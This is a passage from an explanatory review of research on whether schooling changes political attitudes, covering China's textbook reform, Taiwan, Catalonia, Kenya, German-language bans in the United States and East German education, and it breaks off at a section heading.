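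Provinces switched once they had trained teachers and prepared materials, and richer provinces tended to go first, so the timing was not random. This alone doesn't bias the estimate, because δ absorbs lasting differences between provinces. The estimate could be biased by another event that changed students' views in a province just as the books changed, and that affected one year's entrants but not the previous year's. Earthquakes and economic booms would usually affect both groups of entrants.

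A less obvious problem is that when Hubei switched in 2009, some of the provinces it was compared with, such as Beijing, already had the new books. If the effect in Beijing was still growing, perhaps because teachers were getting used to the material, subtracting Beijing's change would make the effect in Hubei look too small. This probably matters little here, because the first students to use the new books answered much as later students did.

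### The Peking University survey

In April and May 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed a survey invitation to every undergraduate at Peking University, offering payment and a chance to win an iPad. They received 1,954 completed surveys, a response rate of 18.6 per cent. The respondents came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. 1,335 of them had used the new books and 619 the old ones. Only 13 provinces switched books during those years, so the estimate of the books' effect depends on students from those provinces. Students from the other provinces help show how cohorts differed when the books stayed the same.

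Such a low response rate would bias the estimates if the new books had changed who chose to respond, but there is little sign that they did. After allowing for province and year of entry, response rates under the two curricula differed by less than 2 percentage points, and the two groups of respondents had similar family backgrounds. Students also remembered their books well, with about 94 per cent picking out the cover that their province and year of entry predicted.

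The survey questions fell into twelve groups. Where a group had several questions, Cantoni and colleagues combined the answers into an index. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Positive numbers mean that answers moved in the direction the government wanted. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the new books | 95% confidence interval |
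|---|---|---|
| Trust in government bodies | +0.25 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgement | +0.16 | −0.01 to 0.34 |
| Seeing participation as the main feature of democracy | +0.10 | −0.04 to 0.23 |
| Scepticism about markets | +0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
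| Inclusive attitudes to ethnic minorities | +0.06 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a citizen of the world | +0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.03 |
| Political activity | +0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Having worked with minority students | +0.01 | −0.17 to 0.18 |

Five of the twelve effects are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the textbooks had no effect, chance would produce fewer than one significant result on average.

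### Trust, democracy and markets

Most effects on individual questions about government, democracy and markets were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation. A shift at the top of that range would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, which is noticeable but far from a complete change of views.

Trust in local government rose the most, by 0.23 points on the five-point scale, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust in the central government rose by 0.13 points, but it had less room to rise because its average was already 4.0. Trust in the courts rose the least, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. This is odd because the curriculum heavily emphasized the rule of law, and it suggests that the books raised general goodwill towards the authorities more than confidence in the institutions they praised.

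Students who had used the new books thought China was more democratic but were more inclined to doubt that ordinary people could judge who would make a better village head. Together, these views are close to what the government calls "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in politics while one party keeps power.

Some of this change may have come from information rather than persuasion. Students with the new books were 8 percentage points more likely to know that villages elect their heads. A student who learns about these elections might reasonably conclude that China is more democratic than they had thought, without absorbing any ideology. This would still count as indoctrination under Neundorf and colleagues' broad definition, but not under the narrower one.

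The evidence on economic views comes from a single survey question about whether a market economy is always preferable to other systems. The new textbooks raised the share of students who did not endorse this view by 8.7 percentage points. Students who used the new textbooks were also less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits the change in their opinions. This is the only clear effect on behaviour in the survey, and it has little to do with loyalty.

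### Identity, the environment and political activity

The new books contained far more material on the Chinese nation and its unity, but the survey found no clear effect on students' identity. On a scale from "world citizen" to "Chinese", students with the new books placed themselves only slightly closer to "Chinese" than those with the old books. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to say they could imagine marrying someone from another ethnic group, but they reported slightly less trust in ethnic minorities.

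Identity may form earlier than opinions about government, at home or in primary school, and so be harder to change at fifteen or sixteen. The survey may also have missed a real effect. It measured national identity with only one question, and the confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated effect on trust. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed each province its own trend across cohorts, the estimate for national identity rose to about 0.24 standard deviations and became statistically significant. The result is therefore too uncertain to show that the curriculum failed to change national identity.

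Students with the new books showed less concern for the environment on all three questions. They were about 3 percentage points less willing to pay for environmental protection, less likely to make it the country's main goal and less likely to put it ahead of economic growth. Chance could explain the decline, but there is no sign of the increase the government wanted. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to growth, which the government also wanted. The books may also have given the subject too little space to have much effect, and 93 per cent of students were already willing to pay for environmental protection, so few were left to persuade.

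Students taught under the two curricula hardly differed in political activity, which covered voting, planning to vote, Party membership and joining other political groups. They had few opportunities to act differently. Beijing's last local congress election was in 2011, before the first-year students arrived, and older students had had more time to join the Party.

Cantoni and colleagues tried to get round this with the Asian Barometer, an opinion survey that includes older people. Among mainland Chinese respondents with at least twelve years of schooling, about 3 per cent had attended a protest, and those with one standard deviation more trust in local officials were 2 percentage points less likely to have done so. From this they calculated that the new books would make students 15 to 20 per cent less likely to protest or to refuse to pay taxes. The calculation assumes that trust itself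 keeps people from protesting. But people who distrust officials may protest because officials have treated them badly. A textbook that raised their trust would then leave most of their reasons for protesting in place.

### How many students the books persuaded

The median persuasion rate was 8 per cent across all outcomes, including those that moved opposite to the intended direction. More than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20 per cent. The rate for scepticism about markets was 24 per cent, because the books raised scepticism by 8.7 percentage points and about 36 per cent of students were not already sceptical.

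Some of the highest persuasion rates mean less than they seem to. The rate for not buying bonds is about 50 per cent, but very few students bought bonds, so this reflects a change of only 2.6 percentage points. For questions answered on a scale, Cantoni and colleagues counted a student as persuaded if the answer rose to the median or above. Trust in local government has a rate of 47 per cent, but the median answer was 3 out of 5, so many of the students counted as persuaded may only have moved from distrust to neutrality.

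In an earlier summary on the policy site VoxEU, based on their 2014 working paper, the same economists put the persuasion rate at around 20 per cent. The published article's median of 8 per cent is a better guide to the typical outcome. It is still at the upper end of the 3 to 8 per cent the article cites for Fox News, but a compulsory course with an exam could be expected to persuade more people than a television channel they can switch off. The rates measure only the effect the new textbooks had beyond that of the old official ones.

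According to the VoxEU summary, using the new textbooks moved students' belief that China is democratic by about 25 per cent of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of only 10 per cent of a standard deviation.

### Testing other explanations

The estimated effect of the new books on students' trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general was almost exactly zero. If the books had made students more trusting overall, or more inclined to give agreeable answers, trust in these groups should have risen too.

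The timing is also consistent with an effect of the new textbooks. Students' views on government and democracy barely moved in the direction the government wanted until their province switched, then jumped with the first cohort to use the new books. Adjusting for education spending, changes of provincial leader and students' backgrounds made little difference. Teaching methods don't seem to explain the results either. The reform was meant to encourage discussion and reduce memorisation, but students under both curricula described their lessons in much the same way.

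Cantoni and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They randomly shuffled the adoption dates among the provinces 10,000 times and estimated the "effect" of each false timetable. If false dates had often produced results as strong as the real ones, the real effects could easily have been due to chance. The test supported much the same conclusions as the ordinary calculations.

The evidence is weaker when the calculation allows for similarities across cohorts among students from the same province. With only 29 provinces, this leaves far fewer independent observations. The p-value for trust, meaning the probability of an estimate at least this large if the books had no effect, rises from 0.006 to 0.062, and the p-value for the belief that China is democratic rises from 0.004 to 0.030. The estimate for that belief also depends more on the choice of model. It falls by almost half, to 0.12 standard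 deviations, when the model includes a separate trend for each province.

The new exam may also have changed who got into Peking University, since students who agreed with the new material might have learned it more easily and scored better. Politics counted for much less in the admission of science students, but their trust in government still rose by 0.30 standard deviations and their belief that China is democratic by 0.21, so selection through the exam is unlikely to explain those results. Scepticism about markets, however, rose by 21 percentage points among humanities students and by only 4 among science students, too little to distinguish from zero. Selection could explain that difference, or humanities students may have been more affected because they studied politics harder.

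In June and July 2014, Peking University students took a paper version of the survey round the dormitories to check whether people who had ignored the email differed from those who responded. Of the 446 students they approached who had not completed the online survey, 347 took part. Eight of the twelve effects had the same sign as in the main survey, which is only mildly reassuring because at least eight would match about 19 per cent of the time if each sign were decided by an independent coin toss. The estimates for trust, perceptions of democracy and markets were close to the original ones but very imprecise because the sample was so small. The estimated effect on doubt about ordinary people's judgement, already one of the less certain results, had the opposite sign.

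### Whether the students meant it

Chinese students have reasons to be careful about what they tell a survey. If students were equally cautious under both curricula, the effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. Preference falsification could still explain the results if the new textbooks changed which opinions students thought it wise to express.

The students were probably not just repeating the official line, although the evidence doesn't prove that their answers were sincere. They answered privately online, and many were openly critical, with 65 per cent giving local government 3 or less out of 5. The questions did not resemble exam questions, and answers covered the whole scale. Effects were not significantly different among more cautious students, who should have been the most anxious to give safe answers. Trust also rose most for local government, which is safer to criticise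 than the leadership in Beijing.

### Party membership in a national sample

The survey of Peking University students cannot show how the textbooks affected ordinary high school graduates, let alone people who never went to university. The effects might be unusually large at Peking University because its students are among the best in the country at learning what textbooks contain. But the students also have a reputation for liberal and critical views, so they might be unusually hard to persuade. More than half had a parent in the Communist Party, though the effect did not differ significantly between them and the other students.

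Li, Luo and Wang (2025) studied a wider group in *Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice*. They used a nationally representative survey of college students and the staggered introduction of what appears to be the same reform. They found that the new curriculum raised the likelihood of joining the Communist Party by 14 per cent and of getting a state-sector job after graduation by 15 per cent. Li (2026) lists the article as forthcoming in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

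This result is compatible with the earlier survey at Peking University, which found no clear effect on political activity. Party membership in that survey was 2.7 percentage points higher with the new books, a relative increase of about 11 per cent, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from zero. The true effect could have been anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10. The larger study makes it more likely that the curriculum changed what students did as well as what they said.

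It is less clear that the extra members were more loyal. *Party Membership as a Signal in China's Labor Market* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 65 per cent of Chinese college students apply to join the Party. Recruitment takes at least two years and favours students with personal qualities that employers want but can't easily observe, so membership helps them find work. In *Job preferences and outcomes for China's college graduates*, 63.8 per cent of the students hoped for a state job. The new books may have made more students want to serve the Party, but they may also have taught ambitious students the doctrine and vocabulary that help an application succeed. Joining takes effort but also brings rewards, so it is weaker evidence of deep commitment than a sacrifice would be.

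### The short time since school

The Peking University survey provides little evidence on how long the effects last. Its oldest respondents had left school in 2009, just under four years before the survey. In the 13 provinces that switched during the period, the first students with the new books graduated in 2010, so the measured effects were less than three years old. Results were similar for earlier and later users of the new books, which suggests that the effects did not vanish in the first year or two, but the comparison covers too short a time to reveal a slow decline.

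The students also still lived under the government that had written the books, and its newspapers and broadcasters repeated many of the same messages. They had not lived through anything like the collapse that Germans experienced in 1945. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), a presentation of the research a decade later, still relied on the 2013 survey. The participants are now mostly in their thirties. Researchers can still tell which textbook they used from their province and year of entry, so they could repeat the comparison to find out how much of the effect remains.

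## Other school reforms, including those that backfired

China's new politics textbooks changed students' opinions of the government but had no clear effect on their national identity. In Taiwan, new history textbooks seem to have changed identity a great deal, although people who used the old books caught up within about a decade. Some school policies had effects their makers didn't want. Longer schooling in China and Kenya seems to have made people more critical of authority, and a ban on German in some American schools seems to have made the children of German immigrants less attached to the United States.

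### Teaching a national identity

In 1949 the Kuomintang, then China's ruling party, lost the civil war and retreated to Taiwan. It hoped to retake the mainland, and it used the schools to make children in Taiwan think of themselves as Chinese. Junior high school pupils spent three semesters on the history of China, which their textbooks usually called "our country", and read only 16 pages about Taiwan. In September 1997 schools began using the *Knowing Taiwan* textbooks. The history volume had 116 pages, filled a year of lessons and treated Taiwan's past as separate from China's.

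*Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) measured the effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Children born from September 1984 onward got the new books, and those born earlier got the old ones. People born a few weeks apart live through the same events at almost the same age, so a sudden difference in identity at the cut-off is probably due to the books. The economists used national surveys from 2003 to 2005, limited to people born within two years of the cut-off, who were then 18 to 23.

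Among those who had used the old books, 61 per cent called themselves Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both. The new books raised this share by about 18 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 46 per cent (18.2 ÷ 39.2). That rate is far above the median of 8 per cent for the Chinese reform, but the 18-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (calculated from the published standard error) of about 2 to 34 points. Leaving out people born between March and May 1984 lowers the estimate to 13 points.

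Chance is still an unlikely explanation. When Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation with 384 false cut-off dates, only four produced a larger effect. They also found no similar jump at the September cut-offs of earlier years, which suggests that being among the oldest in a school year doesn't matter much here.

The effect was about 31 points among people who went on to academic high schools, and close to zero among those who took the vocational track. Chen and colleagues think the academic group had studied the books harder for the entrance exam. The books also had more effect in places with fewer Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group and the one most inclined to identify as Taiwanese. In Germany, by contrast, Nazi teaching added most to antisemitism where it was already strong. One possible reason for the difference is that most young people in Taiwan already held the view the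 books encouraged, so the books could change more minds where fewer people held it. Extreme antisemitism was rare everywhere in Germany, so Nazi teaching may have had many people left to persuade even in the more antisemitic places.

The change in identity had little effect on people's politics. Readers of the new books were no more likely to support independence for Taiwan, or the parties that favour it. Fear of a Chinese attack may explain this. When the survey asked about declaring independence if it would not lead to war, new-book readers were 13 percentage points more likely to agree strongly, from a base of 13 per cent. But total agreement, strong and mild together, rose by just 5 points, which could easily be chance.

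Chen and colleagues also looked at surveys of the same birth cohorts from 2010 to 2015, when they were 24 to 33. By then, readers of the old and new books were about equally likely to call themselves Taiwanese. Readers of the new books had kept that identity, and readers of the old books had moved towards it, as had the rest of the country. The share of people in Taiwan identifying only as Taiwanese rose from 17 per cent in 1992 to 60 per cent in 2015. The new books seem to have hastened a change that most of their readers would have gone through anyway. The old books had taught a view that was becoming less common, and whatever influence they had on identity didn't last much beyond their readers' twenties.

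A later reform in Taiwan, introduced in senior high schools in September 2006, also separated Taiwan's history from China's and devoted much more teaching to Taiwan's. *Not Always a Panacea* (Hong and Lyu, 2024) reports that this made students more likely to express both a strong Taiwanese identity and a strong Chinese one. Hong and Lyu call this a backlash and suggest that the lessons made students think more about identity and look for information on both cultures. The backlash was mild, since the government also got the stronger Taiwanese identity it wanted.

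Catalonia used to look like another success. Under Franco, schools there taught only in Spanish. After a 1983 law, Catalan gradually became the main language of compulsory schooling. *Education, language and identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella, 2013) used a 2001 survey to compare people by how many years they had spent in the new system. Those with more years of Catalan teaching felt more Catalan, even if their parents did not have Catalan origins. They also had different political preferences.

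*Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025) casts serious doubt on this result. Exposure to the reform depended only on year of birth, which a single survey can't separate from age, so Clots-Figueras and Masella had to assume a shape for the effect of ageing. They chose a flexible curve (a fourth-order polynomial). When Caminal and colleagues reran the analysis with a simpler, second-order curve, the effect of Catalan teaching almost disappeared. In one of its two measures, the earlier study also counted people who felt "as Spanish as Catalan" as having a Catalan identity, which put 87 per cent of the sample in that category.

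Caminal and colleagues then used surveys of 18,081 respondents from 2014 to 2020. Support for independence and identification with the Catalan language hardly differed with exposure to Catalan teaching. Each year of Catalan teaching lowered the share who felt "only Catalan" by half a percentage point, or 5 points over ten years of compulsory schooling, from a base of 38 per cent. The ten-year decline was 9 points among native Spanish speakers, from a base of 15 per cent, and there was no such decline among native Catalan speakers.

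The economists suggest that this was a backlash among families who wanted to preserve a Spanish identity. But the figure would also fall if people moved from "only Catalan" to "more Catalan than Spanish" without turning against Catalonia. Native Spanish speakers may have found that they could speak Catalan and keep the identity they grew up with. However, exposure also made them less likely to support independence, which is easier to explain as a backlash. The surveys coincided with a bitter conflict over independence, which may have made people's answers more polarised than they would have been in 2001. In any case, there is no longer good evidence that Catalan teaching made people feel more Catalan.

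### Keeping children in school longer

A government that wants more influence over children could keep them in school longer. China did this, mainly for economic reasons, with a 1986 law that raised compulsory schooling from about six years to nine. Provinces introduced the law between 1986 and 1992. *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism* (De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin, 2026) compared people who were 15 or younger when their province introduced it with people who were already too old for it to apply to them.

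In 2010, the survey asked whether people agreed that the income gap needs to increase for the economy to prosper, which was the official justification for rising inequality. Exposure to the law lowered agreement by 0.054 standard deviations and added 0.79 years of schooling. If the law affected opinions only through schooling, one extra year lowered agreement by 0.054 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.07 standard deviations. De Vera and colleagues used the same method for other outcomes, some from a different survey. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

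| Outcome | Effect of one extra year of school | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that prosperity requires a wider income gap | −0.07 standard deviations | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Seeing government corruption as severe | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Belief that talent is the key to success | −0.11 standard deviations | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Belief that effort is the key to success | −0.12 standard deviations | −0.18 to −0.05 |
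| Satisfaction with the government's performance | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.33 to −0.08 |
| Support for taxing the rich to help the poor | −4 percentage points | −9 to 1 |
| Having a job in the top quarter for prestige | +4 percentage points | 1 to 6 |

Support for taxing the rich fell even though the same people were less tolerant of inequality. De Vera and colleagues think that people who doubted the government's competence also doubted that it would use the money well. Self-interest is probably not the reason, since controlling for income didn't change the drop.

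Exposure to the law raised trust in doctors and in Americans. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that better-educated people are more willing to criticise, because that should have lowered trust in every group. Trust in local officials, or cadres, fell only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

A greater weakness is that the people affected by the law were younger than those it missed. The sample includes up to ten birth years of affected people in each province but at most three of unaffected people. If younger Chinese people were becoming more critical for other reasons, this would look like an effect of schooling. When De Vera and colleagues allowed for a steady trend across birth years, the estimate for an index of the first two outcomes stayed negative, at −0.05, but its confidence interval widened to about −0.5 to 0.4. They find it reassuring that the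 estimate stayed similar in size, but the interval is too wide for the similarity to mean much. Comparisons limited to people within three years of the cut-off also gave negative but statistically insignificant results. The study makes it plausible that schooling increased scepticism but doesn't establish it.

In a sample of 1,443 children, those whose mothers had come under the law scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on an index combining the belief that hard work and intelligence are rewarded, acceptance of inequality and trust in cadres. Fathers' exposure made no clear difference. Mothers may have passed on their doubts, but those exposed to the law were also younger, which could explain the difference.

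An experiment in Kenya offers better evidence on schooling and authority because the participating schools were chosen at random. In 2001 a Dutch non-profit organisation, ICS, ran a scholarship competition for sixth-grade girls in 34 primary schools in Busia, a poor district in the west of the country. Another 35 schools were the control group. Girls with exam marks in the top 15 per cent won about 38 dollars' worth of help with school costs over two years. The competition raised test scores and secondary school enrolment.

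*Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the young women four to five years later, when they were 17 to 21. Those from programme schools were less accepting of political authority and of men's right to beat their wives and children. They also knew more about politics and were less satisfied with Kenya's democracy and economy. The main effects also appeared among girls whose earlier marks gave them very little chance of winning, so the prize money probably wasn't the cause.

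These girls had not gone to especially liberal schools. Kenyan teachers commonly used corporal punishment and taught by rote. The official curriculum also promoted national unity, and an approved textbook for the first year of secondary school described a Kenyan nationalist as someone who puts the country above tribe. Yet ethnic identity, if anything, grew stronger in the programme group, and there were signs that the women had become more willing to accept political violence, though Friedman and colleagues describe the evidence for both as only suggestive. Despite their discontent, the women were no more likely to intend to vote or to take part in community groups.

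The experiment also gave very different results from a simple comparison of more and less educated women. Friedman and colleagues think this is because girls who resist authority tend to get less schooling. If so, the simple comparison would make schools appear to produce obedience that some girls already had.

### Banning German from American schools

In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the American population, and many sent their children to schools that taught partly in German. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, German-Americans were harassed, and a few were lynched. Many states restricted foreign languages in schools, and in 1919 Indiana and Ohio specifically banned German from elementary schools, both public and private. Supporters of such laws expected English-only schooling to make the children more patriotic.

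Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, tested whether this worked. The working-paper version (Fouka 2016) studied men with German-born parents who lived along the borders between Indiana and Ohio, which had bans, and Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. Using difference in differences, Fouka compared men who were of school age when the bans applied with men who were already too old, in states with and without a ban. Fouka began with 30,987 men in the 1920 census and traced 14,593 of them to the census of 1930 or 1940. Fouka also linked army enlistment records from the Second World War to the 1930 census to study military service.

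Men whose schooling the bans affected gave their children names that were more German, by an amount equivalent to the difference between Ted and Adelbert. They were also 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. The marriage result is less secure, because the estimated effect was in the opposite direction until Fouka controlled for the size of the German and total populations in each state.

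The bans made men 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War, when the average rate among the younger men was only 13 per cent. This effect is particularly relevant to loyalty because volunteering meant joining a war against their parents' country.

The comparison has only two states on each side, however, so something other than the bans could have caused the difference. For example, children in Indiana and Ohio might have suffered more anti-German hostility and resented that more than losing German lessons. Fouka replies that campaigns against German were about as intense in Michigan, where a ban failed largely by accident, and that hostility declined after the war. This makes hostility a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since children may remember it differently from adults.

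According to a summary by SIOE, a society for institutional economics, another study by Lleras-Muney and Shertzer found that English-only school laws had very little average effect on immigrant children, including on whether they served in the army in the Second World War. Both studies could be right, because Lleras-Muney and Shertzer averaged over many immigrant groups, most of which had fewer schools of their own to lose. Army service also includes conscripts, who had no choice.

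### Why the results differ

The textbook reforms in China and Taiwan changed what pupils read without changing how long they stayed at school. China's 1986 law and the Kenyan scholarships mostly changed the length of schooling rather than its content. New textbooks can therefore raise trust in the Chinese government while extra years of school lower satisfaction with it.

There is fairly good evidence that teaching content can change the beliefs it targets. Taiwan's new history books affected identity but had a negligible effect on views about social welfare and family life, which they weren't meant to change. The effect on identity was also concentrated among pupils who had probably studied the books most. But the new message fitted the direction in which Taiwanese society was already moving, so this effect does not show that a government can teach any identity it likes.

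The reasons longer schooling might make people more critical are less certain. De Vera and colleagues suggest that it got people into better jobs, where they saw how little talent and effort counted and how badly institutions worked. Their data show that schooling improved people's jobs and may have made them more sceptical, but not that the jobs caused the scepticism. In Kenya, the young women read newspapers more and knew more about politics, which points to information as a cause. Friedman and colleagues conjecture that education makes disadvantaged people less willing to accept their lack of power as natural. That could explain why poor rural girls reacted differently from students at Peking University, many of whom had parents in the Communist Party and good prospects under the existing system. None of these studies varied both the content and the length of schooling for the same kind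 of pupils, so they can't show whether enough political teaching would outweigh the effects of extra years.

To explain the backlash against the ban, Fouka draws on an economic theory in which parents care about passing on their culture and put more effort into it when the school stops helping. If parents only make up for what the school has taken away, their children end up no more German than before. A backlash occurs only if parents do more than that or their children reinforce one another's identity.

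Some of Fouka's evidence fits this account. The backlash was weaker, or even reversed, among men with only one German parent, whose families presumably had less reason to resist. It was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had long supported schooling in German. It was also stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, which makes sense if parents there couldn't rely on neighbours to keep the culture alive. In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka (2023) presents data on German-language Sunday schools and church services as direct evidence that communities compensated for the bans, but what parents said to their children at home still has to be inferred.

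Prussia had a similar result when it tried to Germanise its population through centralised school spending between 1886 and 1911. The spending raised support for nationalist parties overall but strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority, according to research by Cinnirella and Schueler cited by Caminal and colleagues. Family opposition doesn't always make teaching backfire. In Nazi Germany, the teaching seems to have had less effect in left-wing areas, but there is no sign that it made children there less antisemitic.

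Whether parents can choose the language of their children's schooling may matter too. Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues, in *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation*, compared Catalonia with the Basque Country, where parents had that choice, and reported a significant effect of the compulsory policy. This would suggest that compulsion can work by limiting how parents can respond, but the doubts about the Catalan evidence make it a weak basis for a general rule.

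Coercion alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause a backlash. Fouka reads the wider research as showing that assimilation through schools works better when the new identity is attainable and brings rewards, and when governments enforce the policy strictly. French governments in the nineteenth century were quite successful at spreading a national language and identity. But by this reasoning, German-Americans should have been among the easier groups to win over, because they were already well integrated and stood to gain from assimilating.

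## East German schooling cut short by reunification

Most studies of school reform question people who still live under the state that taught them. East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), allows a harder test because that state no longer exists. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990, while millions of its pupils were still at school. People born only a few years apart therefore received very different amounts of East German schooling.

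East Germany also received West Germany's political and economic system ready-made, unlike any other former communist country. Attitudes that survived this change would probably survive a less complete one elsewhere. But reunification brought rapid privatisation and high unemployment, which could have kept people hostile to capitalism regardless of what they had learned at school.

### What the schools taught

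East German education officially aimed to create a "socialist personality", according to *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016). Every child attended the same type of school for ten years. From the seventh grade, two compulsory subjects dealt directly with socialism: civics (Staatsbürgerkunde), which covered Marxism-Leninism and the East German system, and an introduction to socialist production. Together they took up almost 14 per cent of teaching hours in grades 7 to 10. Guidance for civics teachers presented Marxism-Leninism as a science that pupils had to learn with discipline and precision. It also directed teachers to instil "revolutionary optimism" by tracing changes in the international balance of power.

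Loyalty was an explicit goal of East German schooling. Under guidelines in Neuer Weg (1969), a journal of the ruling Socialist Unity Party, pupils were expected to prove their loyalty to the GDR, and schools were to judge their own success by pupils' socialist consciousness and behaviour. An article in Neuer Weg (1973) praised pupils' progress in the tenth-grade exams but conceded that some pupils' good theoretical knowledge did not carry over as it should.

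Pupils had practical reasons to sound loyal. After the tenth grade, most began an apprenticeship, while a minority spent two more years at a high school that led to university. Admission to high school depended partly on an assessment of the pupil's political involvement and identification with the state. The party's youth organisation helped write this assessment. Cheruvu (2023), in *Education, public support for institutions, and the separation of powers*, quotes the historian Mary Fulbrook's judgement that young East Germans learned to become "at least outward conformists".

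### Looking for a bend at 1971

In *The Gendered Persistence of Authoritarian Indoctrination*, Elsayed and colleagues measured the effect of this schooling with a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in an outcome at the point where exposure to a treatment begins to rise or fall. East Germans born between 1945 and 1971 all spent about twelve years in East German schools. Those born in 1971 were 18 and had just finished when the Wall fell. Each later birth year had one year less of this schooling, down to zero for people born in 1984.

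If the schooling affected attitudes, they should also start to change at a different rate around the birth year 1971. The following figures are invented:

| Birth year | Age in 1989 | Years in East German schools | Support for capitalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 20 | 12 | 22% |
| 1970 | 19 | 12 | 23% |
| 1971 | 18 | 12 | 24% |
| 1972 | 17 | 11 | 29% |
| 1973 | 16 | 10 | 34% |

Up to 1971, support rises by 1 percentage point per birth year even though schooling stays the same, so something else must be causing the rise. After 1971, it rises by 5 points per birth year. The estimated effect of one more year of school is the change in slope of the outcome divided by the change in slope of schooling:

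effect = (5 − 1) ÷ (−1) = −4 percentage points

A simple comparison of people born in 1969 and 1973 would attribute the whole 12-point difference to two years of schooling, or 6 points a year. The kink design removes the steady trend of 1 point per birth year, whether it comes from age or generational differences. It assumes that without the change in schooling, the trend would have continued smoothly through 1971.

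### Attitudes before reunification

The first data come from 1989 and 1990, when the Central Institute for Youth Research surveyed about 5,000 East Germans on capitalism, reformed socialism and reunification with West Germany. More East German schooling made both men and women less favourable to capitalism and reunification and more favourable to reformed socialism. The effects were large for a single year of school, with the six estimates (three outcomes for each sex) ranging from −4.1 to +6.7 percentage points.

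This early survey helps separate the effect of East German schooling from that of the schooling that replaced it, which is hard to do with almost all later surveys. By 2017, someone born in 1975 had had less East German schooling than someone born in 1971, but also more schooling under the new system. If the younger person thought better of capitalism, the cause could be either the new lessons or the older person's extra years of the old ones. In 1989 and 1990, the younger respondents had simply had less schooling. Nobody had yet followed the West German curriculum, so their different views can't have come from Western lessons.

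The separation is not quite perfect. Cheruvu says teachers began to experiment and allow open discussion soon after the Wall fell, so pupils still at school in 1990 had some experience of freer classrooms. This should have affected all of them similarly, producing a jump at 1971 more than a bend, but the two may be hard to tell apart in a small survey.

Age is a bigger difficulty because the bend in this survey falls at 18, when people also leave school, start work and become legal adults. Any of these could change how political views vary with age. The survey covered only East Germans, so it can't show whether there was a similar bend at 18 among West Germans that year.

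It is also unclear whether the political lessons were responsible. Most pupils left general school after ten years, so the figure of twelve must include vocational training. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella report that the hours spent on socialist subjects fell by three quarters after the tenth grade, in both high schools and vocational schools. By the time the Wall fell, someone born in 1972 had therefore finished the four years with the most political teaching. If those lessons caused most of the effect, the bend should come closer to 1973 than to 1971. The early survey is probably too small to show which year fits better.

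### Men and women a generation later

To find out what remained, Elsayed and colleagues applied the same method to three surveys from 2016 to 2019. One measured satisfaction with Germany's "social market economy", and another recorded whether people regarded the GDR as a dictatorship. The third covered the voting intentions of more than 614,000 people, which the researchers used to measure support for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party.

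Among men, each additional year in East German schools still lowered satisfaction with the market economy, by about as much as it had lowered support for capitalism in the first survey. More years also made men less likely to call the GDR a dictatorship and more likely to support the AfD. Among women, the estimates were five to ten times smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Elsayed and colleagues tested directly whether men and women differed, because a significant result for men and an insignificant one for women would not by itself prove a difference. The p-values were 0.037 for the AfD, 0.039 for the market economy and 0.074 for the dictatorship question, so the evidence for a difference is reasonable but not overwhelming.

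West Germans born around 1971 showed no similar bend on any of the three questions, so the results for East German men are unlikely to reflect something that happened to all Germans of that age. Women's migration to the West doesn't seem to explain the result either, because East German women born just after 1971 were no more or less likely to move there.

Elsayed and colleagues caution that their estimates apply to people born near 1971 and may not hold for those born in the 1940s. They add that multiplying the estimates by twelve would probably exaggerate the effect of a whole school career, because they think the later years contained more ideology than the earlier ones. They knew only people's year of birth, which gives the method few distinct points to work with. They also urge more caution about the 1989–90 survey and the one on the market economy, which had few respondents near the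 bend and required stronger assumptions about the shape of the trend. These two surveys provide the most direct evidence of persistence, because both included questions about the economic system.

The estimates from 2016 to 2019 also can't show how much of the difference among men comes from East German schooling and how much from what younger men learned in school after 1990. The early survey makes it plausible that the East German lessons had an effect at first.

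### Whether a radical-right vote is loyalty

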